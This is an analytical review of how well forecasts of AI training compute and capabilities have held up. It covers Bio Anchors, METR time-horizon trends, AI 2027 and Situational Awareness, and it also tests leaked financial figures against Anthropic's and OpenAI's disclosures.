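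xAI's experience suggests why that caution made sense. Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The largest training run and the best model had become separate targets. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

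### Did either method see it coming?

Neither method predicted that GPT-5 would use less training compute than GPT-4.5. A trend line doesn't account for how a company divides its chips between experiments and the final training run. Starting from Gemini Ultra, the record at the time, and assuming fivefold growth in training compute a year gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. The trend was therefore right about the industry's record, but only because xAI set it rather than OpenAI.

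A component model includes a term for the share of chips used in training, but the forecaster has to choose its value. Dean assumed the leading company would use 40% of its computing capacity for one run lasting eight months. That assumption led to a forecast of a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, eight times the largest known run.

Dean's estimate of the leader's total capacity was almost exactly right. The forecast missed because of one input set by judgement, the share of that capacity used for a single training run. A hundred thousand Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so even GPT-6, which came out later, used less than 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

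In early 2026 the AI Futures Project named the largest training run as the one possible exception to its good record of forecasting computing power. Its best guess was that no company had yet exceeded GPT-4.5's training compute, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

A component forecaster could still have shown that the 100-fold pattern was unlikely to hold. Under Nesov's assumptions of 40% utilization and three and a half months of training, 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 540,000 H100s. OpenAI had around 460,000 at the end of 2024, and it would have needed to start training early in 2025 to release the model in August. Using 8-bit numbers would have halved the number of chips needed, but the run would still have taken more than half of OpenAI's chips, leaving too few for customers and experiments.

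Nesov's own method did not put a run of that size before 2026, so it gave a better upper limit than the pattern of past GPT models, although it could not predict how far below that limit OpenAI would stay. At least one commenter on AI 2027 bet that no model 100 times bigger would appear before 2027, when chips would be cheap enough, and expected companies to concentrate on fine-tuning and products until then.

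By the time AI 2027 appeared, the new reasoning techniques had been public for about seven months. A forecaster could have responded by lowering their estimate of the share of chips used in the largest training run. But this would have required a judgement about research strategy, which data on factories and power stations could not have supplied.

### Did GPT-6 exceed GPT-4.5?

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and part of Epoch's argument was that this growth could not last. If post-training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and another tenfold increase would require several times the company's whole training budget.

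Epoch AI also cited the large number of chips that OpenAI was about to receive, including at Abilene. It expected the industry to return to the older trend, though perhaps not for long, and acknowledged that shortages of training data could prevent this. The prediction combined a trend with knowledge of a bottleneck and of planned construction.

The prediction was very probably right. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run ever, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was the first to use more than 100,000 GPUs. However, the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no figure for training compute.

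The number of chips allows a rough estimate. With Nesov's assumptions about speed, utilization and training time:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 9.2 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 2.5 times what the same formula gives for GPT-4.5 on 100,000 H100s. Assuming both runs used the same number format and utilization, GPT-6 would have used less total computing power than GPT-4.5 only if it trained for less than about six weeks.

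But only the approximate number of chips is public among these inputs. Two months of training at 30% utilization would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six months on 130,000 chips at 40% utilization, using 8-bit numbers, would give about 4 × 10²⁷. The estimates differ tenfold even though the number of chips, often the most uncertain input, is roughly known.

GPT-4.5's training compute is also uncertain. Outside estimates start at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but allow for as much as 10²⁷, because OpenAI may have used 8-bit numbers and chips at more than one site. The estimates for the two models therefore overlap, and OpenAI's description is stronger evidence than these estimates. That description is still somewhat ambiguous, because "largest" could refer to the number of chips.

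If the central estimate of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is right, OpenAI's training compute grew about 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-6, or threefold a year. Two more 100-fold steps after GPT-4 would have produced 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 200 times the estimate. Fivefold yearly growth would have produced 5.6 × 10²⁷, about six times the estimate. Epoch AI's 2022 projection is closer. Interpolating between its figures for 2025 and 2030 gives about 7 × 10²⁶ for September 2026, although other companies may have trained larger models by then.

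It is also becoming less clear what to count as a model's training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used by a larger model to generate its training data. Axios reports that other models played a significant part in supervising GPT-6's training, which raises the same question. According to the AI Futures Project, outsiders also generally believe that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all continue from one base model. If so, the compute used to pre-train that base could be counted once or for each model.

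Missing figures will also affect forecasts that will soon come due. Epoch AI extrapolated from its database to forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast covers only publicly announced models whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate. If companies disclose less than before, the count could fall short of the forecast even when they train as many large models as the trend implies.

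## How well did forecasts of AI capabilities hold up?

Forecasters who correctly predict the size of training runs still need two estimates to predict what AI models will be able to do, and both are harder to check than a count of chips. One is the pace of algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing power needed for the same result. The other is how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces.

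Where such forecasts have come due, most of the forecasters had expected too little progress.

### How Bio Anchors worked

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a bottom-up forecast of when developers would be able to train transformative AI. It has four main inputs: the computing power needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, the pace of algorithmic progress, the price of computing power and how much developers would spend. The last three determine the effective compute available each year, and the forecast date is when this reaches the amount needed.

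Cotra based the requirement on several "anchors" from biology. Some start from the computation a human brain performs and differ in whether they assume the AI must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. A much higher anchor counts the computation in all animals' brains over all of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them. The median date was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's review of the forecast, puts the required increase at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. At constant *g*-fold annual growth, that takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years, or about 22 years at 3.6-fold and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

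At 3.6-fold annual growth, setting the requirement ten times too high delays the forecast date by only 1.8 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

### One wrong growth rate

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer figures from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten applies the results to Cotra's model as well, since the two had made similar assumptions:

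| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, using Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 2.8x (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |
| Effective compute after five years | 600x | 140,000x |

Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and chip prices, which is impressive given that Cotra made her forecast two years before ChatGPT. They left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the later estimate is about 200%.

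The two growth rates for effective compute differ by a factor of 2.97 per year, which compounds to about 230 over five years. Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, so correcting that input alone would have cut the five-year error to a factor of about 3.5.

Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of six image classifiers. They found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. It had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

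Cotra then chose a slower rate than the study had found, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not yet on transformative AI. This adjustment caused about 30% of the error in the input. The rest came from the choice of evidence, because even the study's own rate would have made effective compute about 65 times too low after five years. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

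The figures on the right of the table combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections for the next few years, so they are not pure outcomes either. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Using that rate instead of 3.6-fold would raise the five-year error to a factor of about 1,300.

Algorithmic progress is also still hard to measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates it at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Cotra's figure of 1.3-fold is below that range, so it was fairly clearly too low, but it is unclear by how much.

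### What became of the criticisms

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford as much as they need. That assumption has not been the problem so far, since the model's price assumptions were close to actual prices. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that readers should be wary of the forecast of algorithmic progress because Cotra had spent so little time on it, and that forecast turned out to contain the largest error.

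Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn also called Cotra's model overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates. Both points have held up. If Cotra had allowed algorithmic progress to range from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, effective compute would have grown between 3.6-fold and 8.3-fold a year, and covering twelve orders of magnitude would have taken between 13 and 22 years.

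Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's approach because he distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such new kind of AI has appeared, and counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a smaller change. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive well before the 2050s, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would replace them. Progress since then has favoured an earlier date, through existing methods. His prediction was easier to get right than Cotra's because it allowed for either possibility and named no year.

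When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, the forecast for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030. This refit shows how much the wrong inputs mattered, but it does not show that the model can predict the date, because Crox used data that neither Cotra nor Davidson had. The new result matches what many forecasters now believe, but that is weak support because they have seen the same data.

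Nobody can score the original median until much later, but the model's confidence already looks doubtful because it assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

### METR's time-horizon trend

Forecasters can also extrapolate a measure of ability directly, without modeling the components. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

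In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached around 50 minutes. It added that growth might have sped up in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

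A plain extrapolation from March 2025 therefore predicted much slower progress than occurred. At the old rate, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 7.2 in twenty months, to six hours. The actual figure was 27 hours, 4.5 times as long. Models would not have reached 27 hours at the old rate until early 2028, about 15 months later than they did.

A forecaster could have done better by using a shorter and more recent window. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extending each rate from there gives very different results:

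| Forecast made in | Doubling time used | Forecast for November 2026 | Error factor (outcome 27 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months (since 2019) | 6 hours | 4.5 |
| August 2025 | 210 days (long run) | 10 hours | 2.6 |
| August 2025 | 185 days (2024) | 13 hours | 2.1 |
| August 2025 | 135 days (2025) | 24 hours | 1.1 |

The last row is almost exactly right, but its 2025 rate came from less than eight months of data, and few forecasters would have trusted it alone. Even ryan_greenblatt described progress in 2025 as only somewhat faster than before. Trusting a steep recent trend can also be a mistake, since the one in OpenAI's 2018 post on training compute did not last.

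The time horizon was growing 3.3-fold a year under the old trend and is now growing about tenfold a year. Cotra's component model put growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's later figure was 10.7-fold. The trend and the model therefore both underestimated yearly growth by a factor of about three. The match is probably a coincidence, because hours of work and effective compute are different quantities.

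### A forecast revised too soon?

Forecasters who noticed the acceleration still had to guess how long it would last. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning, the main new training technique, became a sizable share of all spending on computing power and could no longer grow faster than the total. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

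Cotra, who now works at METR, has published forecasts of the same measure. In January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

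The January forecast may turn out to be the better one. Another six weeks of growth at the November rate would take the time horizon from 27 to about 35 hours, within Cotra's original range. The measurement that prompted the revision was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

However, the comparison is not exact. METR had to write new tasks because the old ones gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, and Cotra had doubted that anyone could measure the true figure by the end of the year.

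### How far can the time horizon be trusted?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

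A constant doubling time also may not mean constant progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

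This could explain part of any speed-up while models were passing through the easy range, but not the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already beyond 30 minutes.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from real work because they have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR warns that its figures resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do in a given time, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In its November update, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

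Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, one extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, considers a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success on track for the end of 2026. Against that figure, the gap is still about 30-fold.

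Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, a forecaster could predict METR's chart perfectly and still greatly overestimate progress in real research. However, four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

### A forecast of delay

The compute-slowdown paper joins the two approaches by asking what would happen to METR's trend if computing power grew more slowly. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress depends in turn on the computing power that developers spend on experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

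growth rate of the time horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing power

where *c* is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows both training and the search for better algorithms.

In the paper, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay nearly the same while training compute varies. The time horizon rose about 2.8-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A single slope fitted both families well, but the researchers do not consider two families decisive evidence.

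Using OpenAI's own spending projections, the model forecasts that AI systems will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI systems reach them later, after spending more time in the slow period. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate rises from two years to seven.

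These delays depend on a slowdown in the growth of computing power, which has not happened yet. In the projection, computing power keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028. OpenAI's capacity grew roughly fourfold in 2025, and the signs of slower growth in world chip sales are not statistically significant. The fast progress of 2026 therefore does not refute the forecast.

It does raise doubts about the constant *c*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* notes that OpenAI's computing power and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. On that basis, a tenfold increase in the time horizon would need roughly ten times the computing power. Fourfold growth would shorten the doubling time only from seven months to about six, much less than the change to 3.6 months.

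Something else must have sped up progress, such as the spread of reinforcement learning or AI systems helping with research. By design, the paper excludes the possibility that AI labour could drive algorithmic progress by itself. If AI now does much of the work behind algorithmic progress, a slowdown in chips might cause shorter delays than the model predicts.

### Grading AI 2027's capability predictions

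Unlike most other forecasts, AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In February 2026 its team put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and capabilities lagged behind computing power. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread started by tdo (2025), had already noticed the gap in August 2025. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, would rise from about 64% in April to 85% by the end of August. The actual score was 75%, so models had made about half the expected gain.

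The scenario's time-horizon forecast was also too early. One commenter read its graph as showing four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes in August, and the commenter could not see how any model would improve on that eightfold before the year ended. None did, though by Todd's account models reached three hours the following April. The scenario's date was off by several months, but this later progress made the commenter's evidence against very fast growth look much weaker.

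The grades rose as more data arrived. In July 2026, AI Futures Project added a note putting the pace at about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. That range is not directly comparable with the February figure, because they had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario came out, which made the scenario's later predictions on that measure harder to reach.

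Revenue grew faster than AI 2027 forecast. The scenario gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that month at around $65 billion, about 1.7 times as much.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. The estimate is uncertain, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up, and at the low end AI would have sped up progress only about 1.2-fold. The estimate also covers only one company, whereas the earlier grades averaged many kinds of prediction.

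If the estimate is right, it is evidence that the team was poorly calibrated. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The model combined several components with extrapolated trends, and its builders are still unsure which part failed.

Over the course of 2025 they also pushed back their forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI, then brought them forward in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened their estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. By November they all expected AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Swings this large suggest that the earlier ranges were too narrow, though frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes.

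### Most other forecasters were slower still

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it even more. Most forecasters thought the 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, eight months later than it did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

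Todd's own forecasts were mixed. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts are within their ranges so far, and the other two were far too low.

Todd blames the choice of trend for much of the error. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new rates. This hedge was sensible, but it made the forecasts too low when the faster trend continued.

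### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) extrapolates three drivers of AI progress separately. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, so that effective compute would grow tenfold a year. The third driver, "unhobbling", is his term for improvements after pre-training, such as teaching models to reason and use tools. He estimated that it would add roughly another half order of magnitude, with wide uncertainty.

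The first two drivers together come close to the 10.7-fold growth given in Crox's report card on Davidson's model. Aschenbrenner had four more years of data than Cotra, so his better match is weak evidence about who forecasts better.

A driver-by-driver audit in June 2025 found the essay roughly on track:

| Driver or indicator | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Audit in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.2x a year | Grok 3 about 2.5 times above the line, several other models below it |
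| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2x a year | 1.6x to 6.3x |
| Unhobbling | About 3.2x a year | 1.6x to 7.9x |
| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2025 | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| AI investment in 2025 | About $300 billion | About $320 billion or slightly more |

The match on algorithms is weak evidence, because the range is so wide that only a badly wrong forecast would fall outside it. Efficiency improves fourfold in three years at a rate of 1.6-fold a year, and 250-fold at a rate of 6.3-fold. The audit's figures for unhobbling are even more speculative, because they come from converting better test scores into equivalent amounts of computing power.

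Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast was right if he meant the size of a single data centre, but too early if he meant the chips used in one training run. Epoch AI's later data show that the largest data centre had reached about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. The forecast appeared to miss because the audit looked for a single training run that used that many and found none.

His revenue forecast is similarly ambiguous. He expected AI revenue to double every six months and reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. A March 2026 review called this the clearest miss, finding at most $60 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. The forecast was therefore almost exactly right for the two companies combined, but too high for any single AI developer.

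Aschenbrenner was more clearly wrong about open models, which anyone can download. He expected them to fade as leading companies kept their algorithms secret, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind those companies' models. His prediction depended on how companies would behave and how fast ideas would spread, which no one could have worked out from his growth rates or a count of chips. The deadline for his best-known claim, that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, is still a year away.

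## How much can a forecast rely on leaks and rumours?

Forecasters who add up components often need figures that no company has published. OpenAI reported the size of GPT-3 and the computing power used to train it in 2020. It withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023, along with details of its hardware, and other leading developers have become similarly secretive. Forecasters still need the number of chips to calculate training compute, so they take it from a newspaper, a leaked document or an outsider's guess. Romeo Dean's forecast for AI 2027 used rumoured specifications for a chip that Nvidia had not yet launched. Trend extrapolation has the same problem when its latest data points are estimates.

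Press reports of company finances have mostly been accurate to within about 10% where later documents make it possible to check them. Rumours about models and chips have either been less accurate or been impossible to check because developers have rarely published the details.

### Ranking the inputs

| Kind of input | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited or regulatory filing | Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2026 | Gives dollars, not chips |
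| Official disclosure | OpenAI's data centre power | The company may not define its terms |
| Permit or satellite record | The size of xAI's sites in Memphis | Doesn't show who uses the chips |
| Press report of internal documents | Anthropic's spending in 2025 | Reporters may misread or select figures |
| Anonymous leak | The number of chips that trained GPT-4 | Nobody can tell how much the source knew |
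| Inference by outsiders | Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips | Depends heavily on judgement |

This order is only a rule of thumb, because a figure's reliability depends on who produced it as well as how it became public. The leaked figures in Zitron's (2026) *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* came from OpenAI's audited accounts, and the *Financial Times* had also verified them. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Although the memo was genuine, the figure was a guess about a competitor. Epoch AI treats it as possibly biased and allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

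The quality of the evidence affects how precisely outsiders can estimate each developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Main evidence | Estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Two well-documented sites | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | Disclosed power | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
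| Anthropic | Leaked memo, checked against spending and known sites | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Estimated share of Google's chips | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Estimated share of Meta's chips | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, even though OpenAI's figure comes from the company itself. A site record can therefore be better than an official disclosure if one developer uses nearly the whole site. The ranges are Epoch AI's judgement of its uncertainty, and only future disclosures can show whether they are wide enough.

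### What OpenAI's disclosure settled

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 384,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

Dean's April 2025 estimate of about 460,000 H100s for the end of 2024 is a fair test of what outsiders could work out beforehand. It is 1.2 times the figure later derived from power and falls within Epoch AI's 90% range of 276,000 to 485,000.

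Epoch AI's own spending-based estimate for the same date is a weaker test because Epoch published it after the disclosure. Its 90% range, 297,000 to 773,000, is also much wider.

OpenAI did not specify whether the gigawatts it disclosed cover only computing equipment or whole buildings. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they cover only the equipment. If they cover whole buildings, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 1.74 million. The figures also probably exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add 25%.

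### Testing leaks against Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that parts of the company's finances had already leaked through drafts and pitches to investors. Several leaks can therefore be compared with the S-1.

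Reuters had seen a draft in September. The draft put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and spending on computing at $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 amount, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) cites the public version for second-quarter 2026 revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. Revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

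| Anthropic's finances | Earlier report | Later document | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion (draft) | 1.02 |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion (draft) | 1.08 |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion (draft) | 1.02 |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion (public) | 1.02 |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion | $11.6 billion (public) | 1.01 |
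| Computing costs, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion | $5.6 billion (public) | 1.07 |

The $4.8 billion comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's attempt to reconstruct the prospectus before Anthropic published it. The $11.5 billion comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The last row is the most impressive because the press reported that figure in May, before the quarter ended.

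Epoch AI had allowed for errors of about 20% in either direction in the reported computing costs for 2024 and 2025, and the draft's figures are well within those ranges. But the table makes leaks look somewhat more reliable than they are. For 2024 and 2025, it compares one leak with another. For second-quarter revenue, it compares a draft with the final version of the same document, which mainly tests whether reporters copied the number correctly.

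Even accurate leaks would not have been enough for an accurate forecast. Reported costs grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, and extending that rate gives $18.5 billion for 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Even if spending stops growing in the fourth quarter, the 2026 total will be close to $29 billion, 1.5 times the extrapolation. Starting from the draft's figures would have given $22 billion, which is still too low by a factor of 1.3. More than half of the error therefore comes from faster growth rather than the leaks.

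### One filing, several totals

A public filing can also leave forecasters with conflicting inputs. Journalists and analysts reached very different totals for Anthropic's future commitments to buy computing power. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully gives $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion.

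Forlini and Mowshowitz probably counted different deals. Forlini also mentions $125.2 billion of data centre leases and up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Adding both to Forlini's total gives $788 billion to $813 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure, although this may count some deals twice. Two forecasters who took their totals from different news articles could differ by a factor of 1.5 while citing the same prospectus.

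Commitments also change quickly. The September draft put the possible value of the xAI deals at $84.5 billion, and within a month the figure had risen by more than 40%. Plans that companies share with investors can change quickly too. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of $600 billion for computing, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company had raised it by July. The February figure was correct when OpenAI shared it, but a forecaster still relying on it in July would have been using an outdated number.

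Suppliers' filings can reveal deals that a customer has not announced. SpaceX's prospectus, published before Anthropic's, showed that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. But Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear only within larger totals in those companies' filings.

Even when a contract's price is reliable, the number of chips it covers can be uncertain. The SpaceX contract costs $15 billion a year, which would rent about 880,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 per hour each, Epoch AI's central assumption for what Anthropic paid in 2024. Augment says the contract covers xAI's Colossus 1 site, which has only about 300,000. Cape Fear Advisors says it covers two sites, and Epoch AI likewise includes part of Colossus 2, which explains some of the gap. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying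 well above the usual price.

For the same reason, the number of chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 remains uncertain despite the new financial figures. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power at 74% of OpenAI's, but press reports put its spending on cloud computing at only 42% of OpenAI's. Using the draft prospectus raises the second figure to 45%, so most of the gap remains. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or because its chips were cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic probably uses alone, held 470,000 H100-equivalents, which is a rough minimum for Anthropic's total.

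### OpenAI's leaked finances

OpenAI's leaked finances have also held up fairly well. In September 2024, *The New York Times* reported from documents prepared for investors that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year and $11.6 billion in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts actual revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The leaked forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 1.13, but the error was in OpenAI's forecast, not the newspaper's reporting.

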